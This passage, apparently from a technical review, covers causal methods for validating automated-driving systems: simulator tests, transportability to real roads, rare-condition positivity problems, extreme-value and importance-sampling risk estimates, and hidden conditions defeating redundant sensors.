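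One set of simulator tests covered three requirements, using four driving programs. Two of the programs were trained networks, and the other two had direct access to the simulator's data about the road and traffic.

The first requirement concerned CARLA's scoring rule, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and by the share of the route driven inside the lane. With the right formula, every penalty that could be checked exactly matched its specified value. Omitting the interaction with lane keeping lowered the estimate for one program to 0.48, a false alarm caused by the analysis.

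The second was that changing the car should not change how well a program drives. Replacing a Lincoln with a much smaller BMW, which neither trained network had driven in training, lowered the average penalty factor of both networks by about 0.11, where 1 means no infraction. The estimates barely changed when Foster and colleagues used only half the data, chosen so that no route appeared with both cars. One of the programs with direct access drove slightly better in the BMW because some scenarios start the car just in front of a red light, where the longer Lincoln is already committing an infraction. Changing the car had therefore also changed its position relative to the light.

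The third requirement was that a new version of CARLA should not run more slowly. Here the unrecorded traffic is a confounder, since more vehicles and pedestrians lengthen both the simulated journey and the computing time. Foster and colleagues dealt with it through an instrumental variable, a variable Z that meets three conditions:

- Z influences the cause X.
- Z influences the outcome Y only through X.
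- Z has no common cause with Y.

If the relations are linear, the effect of X on Y is then

(effect of Z on Y) / (effect of Z on X),

and neither part requires data on the confounder. The instrument was the length of the route. For one of the trained networks, this method gave 4.5 seconds of computing per simulated second in the old version and 6.8 in the new one. To check the result, they modified the software to record the traffic and adjusted for it in the usual way, which gave 4.5 and 6.7.

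The agreement is good, but it was also good without any adjustment. Ignoring the traffic produced a median error of 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds with the instrument. The hidden traffic hardly confounded this relation, so the study shows that an instrument can give sensible answers but does not show that it can remove a large bias.

### Agreement under intervention

A simulator can give a developer false confidence if its conditions are easier than those on the road, or false alarms if they are harder. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. About three quarters try to reduce it, and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement. Only 61 measured more than one of the four things that could be compared: sensor data and perception,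 driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Measuring several of these does not by itself show which differences change whether a system passes a test. For example, more realistic rain is of little use to a developer if the simulated tyres still grip as if the road were dry.

A causal argument needs interventional equivalence, meaning that the same interventions give the same results in the simulator and on the road. Agreement with recorded traffic is a weaker property, because a simulator can match the records even if it reverses the causal direction between speed and detector confidence. No one could check equivalence for every possible intervention, but a safety case needs it only for the interventions its claims depend on, within the operational design domain.

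Koopmann and colleagues propose a check that needs no experiments on the road. The analyst compares the estimates from different valid adjustment sets, as with recorded drives, but uses data from simulator runs with varied traffic. If the estimates differed, that would mean the simulator does not follow the graph. Whether the method can also locate the fault is an open question.

Passing this check is weak evidence on its own, because it tests whether the simulator and the graph fit each other. A simulator built from the graph ought to pass even if the graph is wrong. A simulator could also pass if it made every road twice as slippery as it should be, or if rain had no effect in it, because all the adjustment sets would agree on the same wrong effect. Someone has to measure at least some of the effects outside the simulator.

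### What may differ between simulator and road

An effect measured in a simulator can be used to draw conclusions about the road even if the two differ in some respects. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability gives the conditions for using an effect measured in one setting in another. The analyst draws one causal graph for both settings and marks each variable whose mechanism or distribution may differ between them. The analyst can then use the graph to determine whether the effect applies in the new setting and which data from that setting are needed.

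In the simplest case, only the mix of background conditions Z differs. The effect on the road is then

P_road(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_sim(y | do(x), z) · P_road(z).

Simulation gives the effect under each condition, and road data give how common each condition is. Neurohr's runs spread the target speeds evenly between 25 and 60 km/h, so their average effect may differ from the average on a real street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking the view raises the required deceleration by 1 m/s² for slow cars and by 3 m/s² for fast ones. The average effect is 2 m/s² if half the simulated cars are slow, but 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 m/s² on a street where 80% are slow.

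The formula requires that, for given values of x and z, the same mechanism produces the outcome in both settings. At this junction, that mechanism includes the detector, the brakes and the cyclist. The simulated cyclist never gives way, so if real cyclists sometimes brake, the marked variable is the cyclist's behaviour, and reweighting the speeds cannot correct for the difference.

A wrong mechanism can sometimes be replaced by measurements. If rain affects whether the car stops in time only by lowering friction F, then

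P_road(stop | do(rain)) = Σ_f P_sim(stop | do(F = f)) · P_road(f | do(rain)).

A test track with sprinklers can show how rain changes road friction, so the simulator doesn't need a model of wet roads. It still needs a correct model of how a car brakes at a given level of friction. But rain also affects the camera, which creates a second causal path to the outcome. For that path, the analyst has to know whether the detector responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.

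### Same output, different evidence

If a learned component gives the same output for a real image and a simulated copy, it may still respond differently to the two when conditions change. A steering network, for example, might follow the lane markings in the real image and the edge of the sky in the copy, and arrive at the same angle. If fog then hides the horizon but leaves the nearby markings visible, the simulated test will wrongly predict how the network steers on a real road.

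In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested how often a network's outputs are similar on real and synthetic images while the evidence it uses differs, or the reverse. They took 96 real images from KITTI, a collection of German street recordings, each with a computer-drawn version from the same camera position. They trained ten image generators to produce synthetic counterparts, one with the ordinary training objective and nine with extra terms that rewarded similar outputs or similar evidence. Three networks with fixed weights then processed the real and synthetic images. One predicts the steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks the lane lines.

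To locate the evidence behind an output, a program looks for a small change to the image x that would shift the output by a set amount. It adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

(s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

Here s is a number summarising the network's output, such as the steering angle, and s_target is its original value shifted by 0.1. The second term penalises large changes to the image, and the third, total variation, penalises speckled ones. After 60 or 80 steps, the program selects the smallest change that achieved at least 80% of the shift. The pixels this change alters most are the decisive ones. The program averages the change within each cell of a 16 × 16 grid, and the evidence distance between two images is the mean squared difference between their grids.

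If similar outputs implied similar evidence, the rank correlation between output agreement and distance would be close to −1.

| Network | Correlation of output agreement with evidence distance | 95% confidence interval | Correlation between two ways of measuring the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | 0.11 |

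For steering, the correlation even had the wrong sign. Similar appearance did not predict the distance any better. A standard measure of how alike two images look to people correlated with the distance at no more than 0.22 in absolute value, and a comparison of the networks' internal activity at no more than 0.20. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, the correlations with output agreement were all between −0.08 and 0. One measure of appearance had a somewhat stronger correlation there for the drivable area, at −0.41. Poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to have less influence in the synthetic versions across all the images.

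A weak correlation could also mean that the evidence distance measures nothing useful, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch to match the original network's prediction, so both copies agreed with the original equally well and could not have been told apart by their outputs. For the first copy, the method found 3.5 times as much evidence in the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's evidence distance from the original was about twice that of the second.

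The last column of the table compares the distance with one from a simpler method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The results for steering and lane lines call for caution because the two distances are meant to measure the same thing but have a correlation of only about 0.1. A weak correlation of either with output agreement is therefore unsurprising. The result for the drivable area is more convincing because the two methods agree there.

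The synthetic images were also rather poor. With the ordinary generator, the drivable areas in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average, so most pairs did not have matching outputs. A simulator good enough for safety testing might give different results. The extra training terms did not help either, as none of the nine generators brought the evidence significantly closer than the ordinary one did.

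Safaei and colleagues recommend using the method as a screen. A large distance is a reason to distrust a simulated test, but a small distance is not enough to show that the test can be trusted. The screen takes only about a second per image and network. For a causal claim about fog, a developer can then make a more direct comparison of how much fog raises the miss rate in real images and in simulated ones.

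### Real fog and wet tracks

That comparison requires real fog that the tester can switch on and off. In a fog chamber, the tester sets the density while the target, lighting and sensor stay the same, so weather is no longer tied to traffic or time of day. The drawback is that the chamber is short. For example, in a 30 m chamber with a fog density of 0.06 per metre (a visibility of 50 m), a car at the far end keeps e^(−0.06 × 30) = 17% of its contrast by Koschmieder's law. A car 100 m away in fog with a visibility of 165 m keeps almost the same share, so the chamber can reproduce the loss of contrast. But the car at 30 m looks more than three times as large, which makes it easier to detect. The chamber is therefore better suited to testing the fog equation and the sensor than to estimating the detector's miss rate on a motorway.

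Researchers have also measured how weather affects automotive lidars. Koopmann and colleagues point out that such measurements could supply the probabilities in a causal model, and mention a team that had published both lidar data and an informal diagram of what disturbs the sensor. The team can use the graph to decide which conditions to record with each measurement, and use the measurements in place of the experts' guesses.

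On a test track, the order of the runs matters. A wet surface stays slippery after the sprinklers stop, and tyres and brakes warm up during the day. If the testers do all the dry runs in the morning and all the wet runs in the afternoon, temperature is confounded with surface wetness. They can avoid this by randomising the order in blocks and letting the surface dry in between.

The number of runs testers need depends on the outcome they measure. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dummies, they would need about 3,000 runs without a miss. Comparing detection distances takes far fewer runs. If the distance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 m, about 25 wet and 25 dry runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 m. If spray shortens the distance by 12 m on the track but only by 4 m in the simulator, the simulator underestimates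 the effect of spray, and testers can discover this in a few days.

Tests can also combine a prototype vehicle with simulated surroundings, which Koopmann and colleagues suggest as a possible step towards results that carry over to real traffic. For example, the car could brake on a wet track for a simulated pedestrian. The tyres, brakes and water would be real, and only the pedestrian's appearance and behaviour would depend on the simulator.

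### Randomised trials in traffic

A randomised trial on the road would give the most direct evidence about the road. Koopmann and colleagues object that other road users have not consented to such a trial, and that each trial addresses only one causal question. A graph with forty variables would therefore need a great many trials. Koopmann and colleagues also consider a trial ethically justifiable only if the developer can expect, with reasonable certainty, that it will reduce the danger or leave it unchanged.

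A software update meant to improve safety meets that condition, and a fleet operator often has to release it in stages anyway. If the operator chooses at random which vehicles get it first, the early offer is an instrumental variable. It affects whether a vehicle has the update but has no connection with the state of its tyres, which was the hidden cause in the earlier skid example. Suppose that 80% of the vehicles with an early offer have the update after a month and 20% of the others have obtained it some other way. The two groups skid 7.92 and 9.48 times per 100,000 km. The effect of the update is

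(7.92 − 9.48) / (0.80 − 0.20) = −2.6 skids per 100,000 km.

If the update works equally well on all vehicles, it lowers the rate from 10.0 to 7.4, a ratio of 0.74. The garage survey of worn tyres led to the same figure, but this method doesn't require anyone to inspect tyres or even think of them as a possible confounder. The method would fail if the offer changed something else, for example by reminding owners to have their car serviced. The trial also provides no evidence about conditions that did not occur during that month.

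### Learned world models as test environments

A learned world model can replace the hand-written simulator. The network takes the last few seconds of a drive and a proposed action, and generates what the cameras would record next. Since nobody wrote its equations, there is no worry that a programmer built the graph under test into the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the output is still synthetic, even if the network learned its appearance from real measurements. Safaei and colleagues count world models among the methods that can improve realism without proving that a detector relies on the same evidence.

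A network that generates simulated driving scenes can also treat an intervention as an observation. In the recorded drives it learns from, a driver may brake for a hazard far ahead that the camera barely shows, and the car in front often brakes for the same hazard a moment later. The network can therefore learn that braking predicts a slowing car ahead. If a tester then makes the planner brake when there is no hazard ahead, the network may generate a car in front that slows down too.

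This error could hide a dangerous planner. If a planner never braked, the model would get no sign of a hazard, so the car in front would keep going and the planner would appear safe. A tester can check for the error by running the model many times from the same recorded seconds, with and without the automated vehicle braking, and comparing what the car ahead does in the next second. The car ahead should behave the same in both cases, because its driver doesn't normally react that quickly to a car behind. Repeated drives with different manoeuvres, like those in *BranchDrive*, could supply training data without this confounding, though so far they come from a conventional simulator.

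Changing the weather in a learned world model calls for a similar test. When a tester adds rain, umbrellas and wet asphalt should appear because rain causes them, but bare trees and an early dusk should not, even if most of the rainy recordings come from November. If they do, the tester has measured the effect of a November day rather than of rain alone, and the model's realism makes the mistake harder to notice.

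## Rare conditions that the model includes but the data barely cover

A causal graph can include dense fog, black ice and a low sun even if the fleet has hardly ever driven in them. The arrows show that these conditions matter, but the estimates of their effects then come from few records or none. This is a failure of positivity, the requirement that every combination of conditions used in an estimate has some chance of occurring in the data. Positivity tends to fail for dangerous combinations because drivers and planners avoid them. For example, few people drive fast on ice, so there are few records of what happens when they do.

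*Doubly robust estimators for the average treatment effect under positivity violations* (2018) calls a violation theoretical if a combination has a true probability of zero, and empirical if its estimated probability is close to zero. If a planner never exceeds 60 km/h in heavy rain, its logs will contain no record of 80 km/h in heavy rain however far the vehicle drives, so engineers cannot estimate the effect of that speed from the logs without a further assumption. If the planner does reach 80 km/h in heavy rain once in a million kilometres, they can in principle estimate the effect from the logs, but the estimate will vary widely from one sample to the next. *Positivity* (2022) points out that an empty cell in a table looks the same in both cases. Engineers can often find out which case applies to an automated vehicle by reading its planner's speed rules.

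In the luminance example of Gansch and colleagues, an estimate is less precise because few scenes cover a rare condition. The interventional miss rate for high luminance gives snow a weight of 10%, but bright snow scenes make up only 1% of the data. A sample of 1,000 scenes has about 400 bright ones, and about 10 of those show snow. These roughly 10 scenes account for 38% of the variance of the estimated miss rate. The estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.1-point difference between the interventional rate of 5.85% and the observed rate.

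If the sample happens to contain no bright snow scenes, the adjustment formula has a gap. A common remedy is trimming, which *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes as dropping the records in regions without overlap. Here the engineer would drop snow and get

(0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 8.0%) / 0.9 = 5.3%.

The figure is lower than 5.85% only because trimming removed the worst weather. It is correct for a vehicle that does not drive in snow, so the developer can use it if the safety claim also excludes snow.

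### Thirty million scenes

Conditions that are individually quite common can form a very rare combination. Suppose the sun is low in 2% of scenes, the road is wet in 2.5%, and a pedestrian is partly hidden in 2%. If the three occur independently, they coincide in

0.02 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 1 scene in 100,000.

To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of these pedestrians, the developer needs about 3/0.01 = 300 cases without a miss, by the same rule as for collision-free driving. Collecting them takes about 30 million scenes, or 83,000 hours of driving at one scene every ten seconds. Twenty test cars driving eight hours a day would need almost a year and a half, while a thousand robotaxis would need less than two weeks.

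A large operator can therefore collect enough cases of this combination to support a miss rate of 1%, but that is a weak target. The pedestrian claim discussed earlier allowed 1 miss in 1,000 in heavy rain, and supporting that rate for this combination would take 300 million scenes. The cases must also come from separate encounters, not from several frames of the same one.

Betschinske and colleagues report that companies commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software, so they don't have to repeat the drives after every update. But changing a sensor, or its position on the car, requires new drives. The developer also has to keep the rare scenes out of the training data, even though the network has the most to learn from them.

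### Fog and the average miss rate

An overall miss rate reveals almost nothing about a rare condition. Take a detector that misses 5.5% of objects in the conditions tested so far, and add a fog state that occurs in 0.1% of cases. Nobody knows the miss rate m in fog. The overall rate is

0.999 × 5.5% + 0.001 × m,

which is 5.49% if the detector never misses anything in fog and 5.59% if it misses everything. A developer can therefore report an overall rate of between about 5.5% and 5.6% without a single recording in fog, while the rate in fog itself may be anything from 0 to 100%.

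This interval is a bound, calculated by replacing the missing data with the best and worst possible values. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops such bounds for causal effects and finds that their width is proportional to the size of the group without data. In a valley that has fog 5% of the time, the same detector's overall miss rate could be between 5.2% and 10.2%.

Even a narrow bound on the number of misses can leave a wide bound on the number of collisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision in ordinary conditions, but one in 20 does in fog, where other road users also see less. Among 100,000 objects, there would be 5.5 collisions in ordinary conditions and between 0 and 5 in fog. Fog could therefore nearly double the number of collisions, even though it can change the miss rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

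The developer can also use the worst case to work out how much fog data it needs. If the safety claim allows 6 collisions per 100,000 objects, fog can add at most 0.5, so the detector may miss up to 10% of the objects in fog. To support that figure at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30 fog cases without a miss, which a fleet would find among roughly 30,000 cases. If the claim allowed 11 collisions, it would hold even if the detector missed everything in fog, so the developer would need no fog data to support it. People crossing the road in fog could then face a much higher risk than the average, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for each condition as well as one for the average.

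### What bins do to extremes

Dividing a continuous variable into bins fills the empty cells by merging extreme cases with milder ones. Gansch and colleagues note that quantifying continuous distributions accurately takes a lot of data, so analysts often turn them into categories. Koopmann and colleagues use a single category, "reduced friction", for every friction coefficient of 0.4 or below. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), however, the braking distance is about 51 m at a coefficient of 0.4 and 204 m at 0.1.

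The average for such a bin mainly describes its most common members. If 99% of the slippery records come from wet roads with a friction coefficient of 0.35 and 1% from ice with 0.1, the average braking distance is 60 m. In a colder region where ice makes up 30% of the same bin, the average is 102 m. The effect of setting friction to "reduced" in the model therefore depends on the mix of slippery roads in the records. Splitting the bin solves this problem, but the new bin for ice may be almost empty.

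The analyst can use bins where data are plentiful and an equation elsewhere, provided there is good reason to trust the equation there.

### Equations that reach beyond the data

The braking formula has such a reason behind it. A car of mass m travelling at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². If it brakes as hard as the road permits, friction removes energy μmg for every metre travelled. The car stops when friction has removed all of it, so

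½mv² = μmgd, and therefore d = v² / (2μg).

At 20 m/s, the braking distance is 25 m for a friction coefficient μ of 0.8 and 204 m for a μ of 0.1. An engineer who has tested only on dry and wet asphalt can still use the second figure, because ice changes μ but not the energy balance.

The equation still leaves some uncertainty. At low friction, a small error in μ changes the stopping distance considerably. If the true coefficient is between 0.08 and 0.12, the car needs between 170 and 255 m to stop. On deep water, where the tyres begin to float, μ also falls as speed rises, so a value measured at low speed is too high for a fast car. But an engineer knows about these weaknesses in advance and can measure them.

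A detector's error curve has no comparable support. The table combines contrasts from Koschmieder's law with invented test results.

| Visibility | Contrast kept by a car 40 m away | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 74% | 1% |
| 200 m | 55% | 2% |
| 100 m | 30% | 4% |
| 50 m | 9% | Not tested |

The miss rate doubles each time the visibility halves, which suggests 8% at 50 m. But a network that stops recognising cars once their contrast falls below 20% would fit the three measurements equally well and miss nearly every car at 50 m. Physics justifies the 9% in the second column, but nothing in the table justifies any particular number in the third. Training determined the network's response to low contrast only to the extent that the training images included low contrast.

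If the arrow from fog to missed cars is split into two, one from fog to contrast and one from contrast to misses, the physical argument supports only the first. Evidence for the second may come from thinner fog. A car 80 m away in fog with 100 m visibility keeps 9% of its contrast, the same as a car 40 m away in fog with 50 m visibility, and the fleet may already have recorded many cars in the thinner fog at that distance. They look half as large as the nearer cars, so if the detector finds them reliably, it will probably find the nearer ones in thicker fog too. This inference fails if fog also affects the detector in some other way, for example through halos around headlights.

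A developer who cannot get more evidence can assume a limit on how fast the miss rate rises as visibility falls. Suppose the claim requires a miss rate of at most 20% at 50 m. Starting from 4% at 100 m, the rate may rise by up to 0.32 percentage points for each metre of lost visibility. Between 200 and 100 m it rose by 0.02 points per metre, so the curve would have to become more than 16 times steeper for the claim to fail. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) derives bounds from this kind of restriction, known as a Lipschitz condition. In its numerical tests, the intervals missed the true value more often when the assumed limit was too low, and far more often when it was much too low. For the network with a contrast threshold, the developer's limit would be much too low. Giving the factor of 16 makes the assumption clear, but an engineer still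 has to argue that the detector has no such threshold.

### From near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory is another way to estimate the probability of events more extreme than those in the data. It models the largest values of a quantity, such as the highest river levels in a century, using distributions that apply to the tails of many different quantities. For traffic, the analyst chooses a measure of danger, fits a tail distribution to the near misses, and uses it to estimate how often the measure would reach the value that corresponds to a collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that applied this method to the perception data of automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

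The usual formula for values above a threshold u is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−(x−u)/σ). Suppose a vehicle's brake threat number exceeds 0.6 once per 1,000 km. Above 1, the vehicle cannot stop in time. With σ = 0.05, the result depends heavily on ξ:

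| Shape ξ | Expected distance between failures to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 360,000 km |
| 0 | 3 million km |
| −0.1 | 9.8 billion km |

After 100,000 km the analyst has about 100 near misses, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 for ξ. All three rows are therefore compatible with the data.

In real traffic, however, Åsljung's estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a collision-free test, according to Betschinske and colleagues. Betschinske's group considers the approach very promising but found no criteria for choosing the measure of danger. The choice matters because many measures assume that vehicles keep a constant speed and travel straight, and *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) warns that this can bias them, especially in turns.

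A causal graph helps to expose a more basic problem with rare conditions. The extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. Suppose ordinary driving produces the near misses just described, with ξ = 0, and ice adds an average of one more per 100,000 km, with a larger scale of σ = 0.2. Ice then causes 1% of the near misses but 80% of the failures to stop. More than a third of 100,000 km samples would contain no near misses on ice. The fitted tail would describe ordinary traffic and give 3 million km between failures, when the true figure is about 600,000 km. Fitting a separate tail for each condition in the graph would avoid the mixture, but a sample of this size would typically have too few near misses on ice to fit one.

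### Causes of extremes

Some statisticians have begun to combine extreme value theory with causal models, a field that *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) describes as having emerged only recently. Engelke, Gnecco and Röttger (2025), in *Extremes of structural causal models*, study what happens to an SCM when one of its variables becomes extremely large. They first put all variables on a common scale of rarity,

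X* = −ln(1 − F(X)),

where F(X) is the share of observations at or below X. A value exceeded once in 100 observations becomes 4.6, and one exceeded once in 100,000 becomes 11.5. If the model's equations satisfy certain regularity conditions, the extremes follow a simpler SCM. Its graph has no arrows that the original lacks, and it may have fewer.

An arrow in the causal graph is left out of the graph of extremes if an extreme value of the cause does not produce an extreme value of the effect. Suppose, for example, that even a cloudburst lengthened braking distances only moderately, and that the longest distances all came from ice. The graph of extremes would then have no arrow from rain to braking distance, and a developer concerned with the longest distances could concentrate on ice.

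Applying this to a detector is harder. The theory assumes continuous variables, but a detector either finds an object or misses it, so the analyst would need a continuous outcome such as detection distance. The regularity conditions also concern the limit, so a detector could satisfy them and still fail abruptly in fog that is thicker than any recorded but not thick enough for the limit to be a good approximation. One of the two learning algorithms of Engelke and colleagues starts from an estimated graph of the whole system and only removes arrows, so it cannot restore an arrow if an expert left it out because its effect was invisible in ordinary weather. Engelke and colleagues illustrate the methods on the Danube basin, where the direction of flow is known.

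Hidden common causes, or confounders, are a further difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) shows that, in linear models, a confounder stops mattering in the extremes if it has a light tail, meaning that its very large values are extremely rare. A confounder with a sufficiently heavy tail can produce the same pattern as a direct causal effect. For example, if violent storms cause both extreme spray and extreme braking by other drivers, the data may look as if the spray caused the braking. The conditions that most worry safety engineers, such as storms, may plausibly have heavy tails.

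### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

A simulator can produce rare encounters on demand, and importance sampling corrects the result for their artificial frequency. Let P(x) be the probability of an encounter x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each simulated crash then counts with the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 encounter in 100,000 on the road, and testers raise this to 1 in 10 in simulation. In 1,000 simulated encounters, the car meets 100 dangerous cut-ins and crashes in 20 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001, which is the road frequency divided by the simulated frequency, so the estimated rate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 2 crashes per million encounters. At the road frequency, 1,000 encounters would most likely have included no dangerous cut-in.

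In heavy traffic, it is difficult to choose which vehicle should misbehave and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to make that choice. According to the University of Michigan's engineering news site (Michigan Engineering, 2023), they trained the vehicles' networks only on safety-critical data. Leaving out the uneventful moments made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

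Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose using this in a test run by an independent body. At each moment, their program takes each nearby vehicle, multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the probability that it would cause a crash, and adds up the results. It then makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to make dangerous manoeuvres. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers.

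The test found real faults. In one, the car got stuck in a small roundabout after replanning its path around an entering vehicle. The software's developers fixed this error. In another, the car stopped at a green light for a vehicle that had a red light, because the car's prediction module ignored traffic lights.

The result is less informative as an estimate of risk. A system that crashes every 330 miles doesn't need accelerated testing, since a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would give about ten crashes. The method is meant for systems that crash every few hundred thousand miles, and this experiment does not show how precise it would be for them. Its precision depends on a model of human driving, which predicts whether a manoeuvre would cause a crash. If the automated car has trouble with a manoeuvre that people handle easily, the program will seldom select that manoeuvre, and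 the few resulting crashes will carry large weights.

The estimate that Liu and colleagues call unbiased is unbiased only relative to P(x), their model of traffic. The model's crash rate for human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, is close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, partly because they adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to reproduce the real distribution of crashes. The model also leaves out most of the conditions in this section. They tested in sunny or cloudy daytime weather and gave the software the true positions of all objects, bypassing its perception system. Because fog has zero probability in their simulation, reweighting the results cannot recover the risk of fog.

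In their second test, of 14 driving skills, they assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar untested cases. The range of cases treated as similar is smaller where the danger is higher. In the worked example, they set the probability of a hidden failure within that range to zero. Without this assumption, if the 36 cut-in cases that Autoware passed were a random sample, they would show only that it fails in fewer than 8% of such cases. The roundabout fault is evidence against the assumption, because it occurred only at particular, subtly different positions of the two vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues also report that behaviour does not always vary smoothly between tested cases.

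### Collecting the missing data

Engineers can send a fleet to record rare conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. In the luminance example, the best share of snow among 400 bright recordings would be about 13% instead of 2.5%. This would cut the standard error from 1.6 to 1.1 points, about as much as nearly doubling the sample.

The fleet should select recordings by their conditions rather than by the detector's performance. If cars upload only scenes in which the detector's confidence was low, misses will be overrepresented and the calculated miss rate will be too high. Selecting by weather and light leaves the miss rate within each condition unchanged, as long as the selected drives don't differ in other relevant ways. Betschinske and colleagues raise this concern about test routes chosen for their difficulty. If failures merely correlate with a route, the developer has no valid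 basis for reducing the required distance. They found no published use of importance sampling to correct test drives on real roads.

However, a developer should not spend the whole budget on rare conditions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Unusual conditions could still be more dangerous than ordinary ones. If they made up 1% of the driving and 10% of the crashes, their crash rate would be 11 times the rate in ordinary conditions.

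The causal graph can save the most data by showing which conditions need not be observed together. In the hidden pedestrian example, suppose a wet road affects only braking, while low sun and occlusion affect only detection. The developer can then measure braking on a wet test track and needs recordings only of hidden pedestrians in low sun, which occur in 1 scene in 2,500. Collecting 300 of these cases takes 750,000 scenes, compared with 30 million if the road also had to be wet.

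The saving depends on the graph leaving out an arrow that, in this example, probably exists, because wet asphalt reflects a low sun into the camera. A few staged tests of the full combination can reveal the error. Suppose the graph implies a miss rate of 1%, and the detector misses a dummy in three of ten runs on a wet track facing the sun. The graph is then almost certainly wrong, because at a 1% miss rate, three or more misses would occur in only about one in 9,000 sets of ten runs. Ten runs without a miss would not show that the graph is right, because even a detector that misses one pedestrian in five would get through about one set in nine without a miss.

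## Conditions and mechanisms missing from the model

More test driving improves the estimates for conditions in the graph, but it cannot correct for a condition missing from it. Suppose road salt dries to a film on the sensors and makes the detector miss pedestrians. If the graph has no variable for salt, those misses count towards the miss rate for conditions it does include, such as cold, dry weather. A larger sample makes that rate more precise, but the rate still averages over clean and dirty sensors, so it will be wrong in a town that salts its roads more heavily.

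A graph can include every relevant condition and still be wrong. Two conditions that are harmless separately may trigger a dangerous reaction together. If the developer tested them one at a time and assumed that their effects add up, the model's estimate of their combined effect will be too low.

Mechanisms can also change after the developer has measured them. The rider of an electric scooter stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 25 km/h. A prediction network trained before scooters became common may treat the rider as someone walking at 5 km/h, in which case its two-second forecast would be 11 m short. The type of road user already influenced the forecast, so the graph needs no new arrow, but the equation for that influence no longer fits current road users.

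### Two sensors and one hidden condition

An omitted cause does most damage where a safety argument multiplies small probabilities, as it does for redundant sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of objects. If they fail independently, both miss the same object with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million.

Now add an unlisted condition that occurs in 1 encounter in 100,000 and blinds both sensors. The joint miss rate becomes

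0.00001 × 1 + 0.99999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Each sensor's own miss rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.101%. Even if the developer knew these two rates perfectly, multiplying them would give 1.02 in a million, so no amount of separate testing corrects the estimate.

Improving the sensors in ordinary conditions hardly lowers the real joint rate. If both sensors became ten times better, the predicted rate would fall by a factor of 100, but the real one only from 11 to 10 in a million. In the hypothetical system of Gansch and colleagues, whose sensors each miss more than 1% of objects, the same hidden condition would raise the joint rate by only about 5%. In BMW's example of a blocked lane, a condition like this in two of the three channels would by itself exceed the limit by a factor of 20.

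The developer can detect the problem much sooner from joint data than from a single sensor. In 270,000 encounters, the developer would expect about three joint misses with the hidden condition and 0.27 without it. The chance of at least two joint misses is 80% with the condition and 3% if the sensors are independent, so seeing two is good grounds for rejecting independence. Detecting the shift from 0.1% to 0.101% in a single sensor's miss rate would take around 60 million encounters, and the developer would already have to know the rate without the condition. Showing that the joint miss rate is below one in a million takes more joint data than finding the fault does, about 3 million encounters without a joint miss.

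The developer can count these encounters only if something else reveals the object, because an object that both sensors miss doesn't appear in their detections. The developer can look for it in later recordings from closer range, or add a third sensor. Human labellers help less if they work from the same camera images, since they can't mark a pedestrian hidden by the salt.

### A power cut in San Francisco

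On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step during early deployment, and the step had worked in smaller outages.

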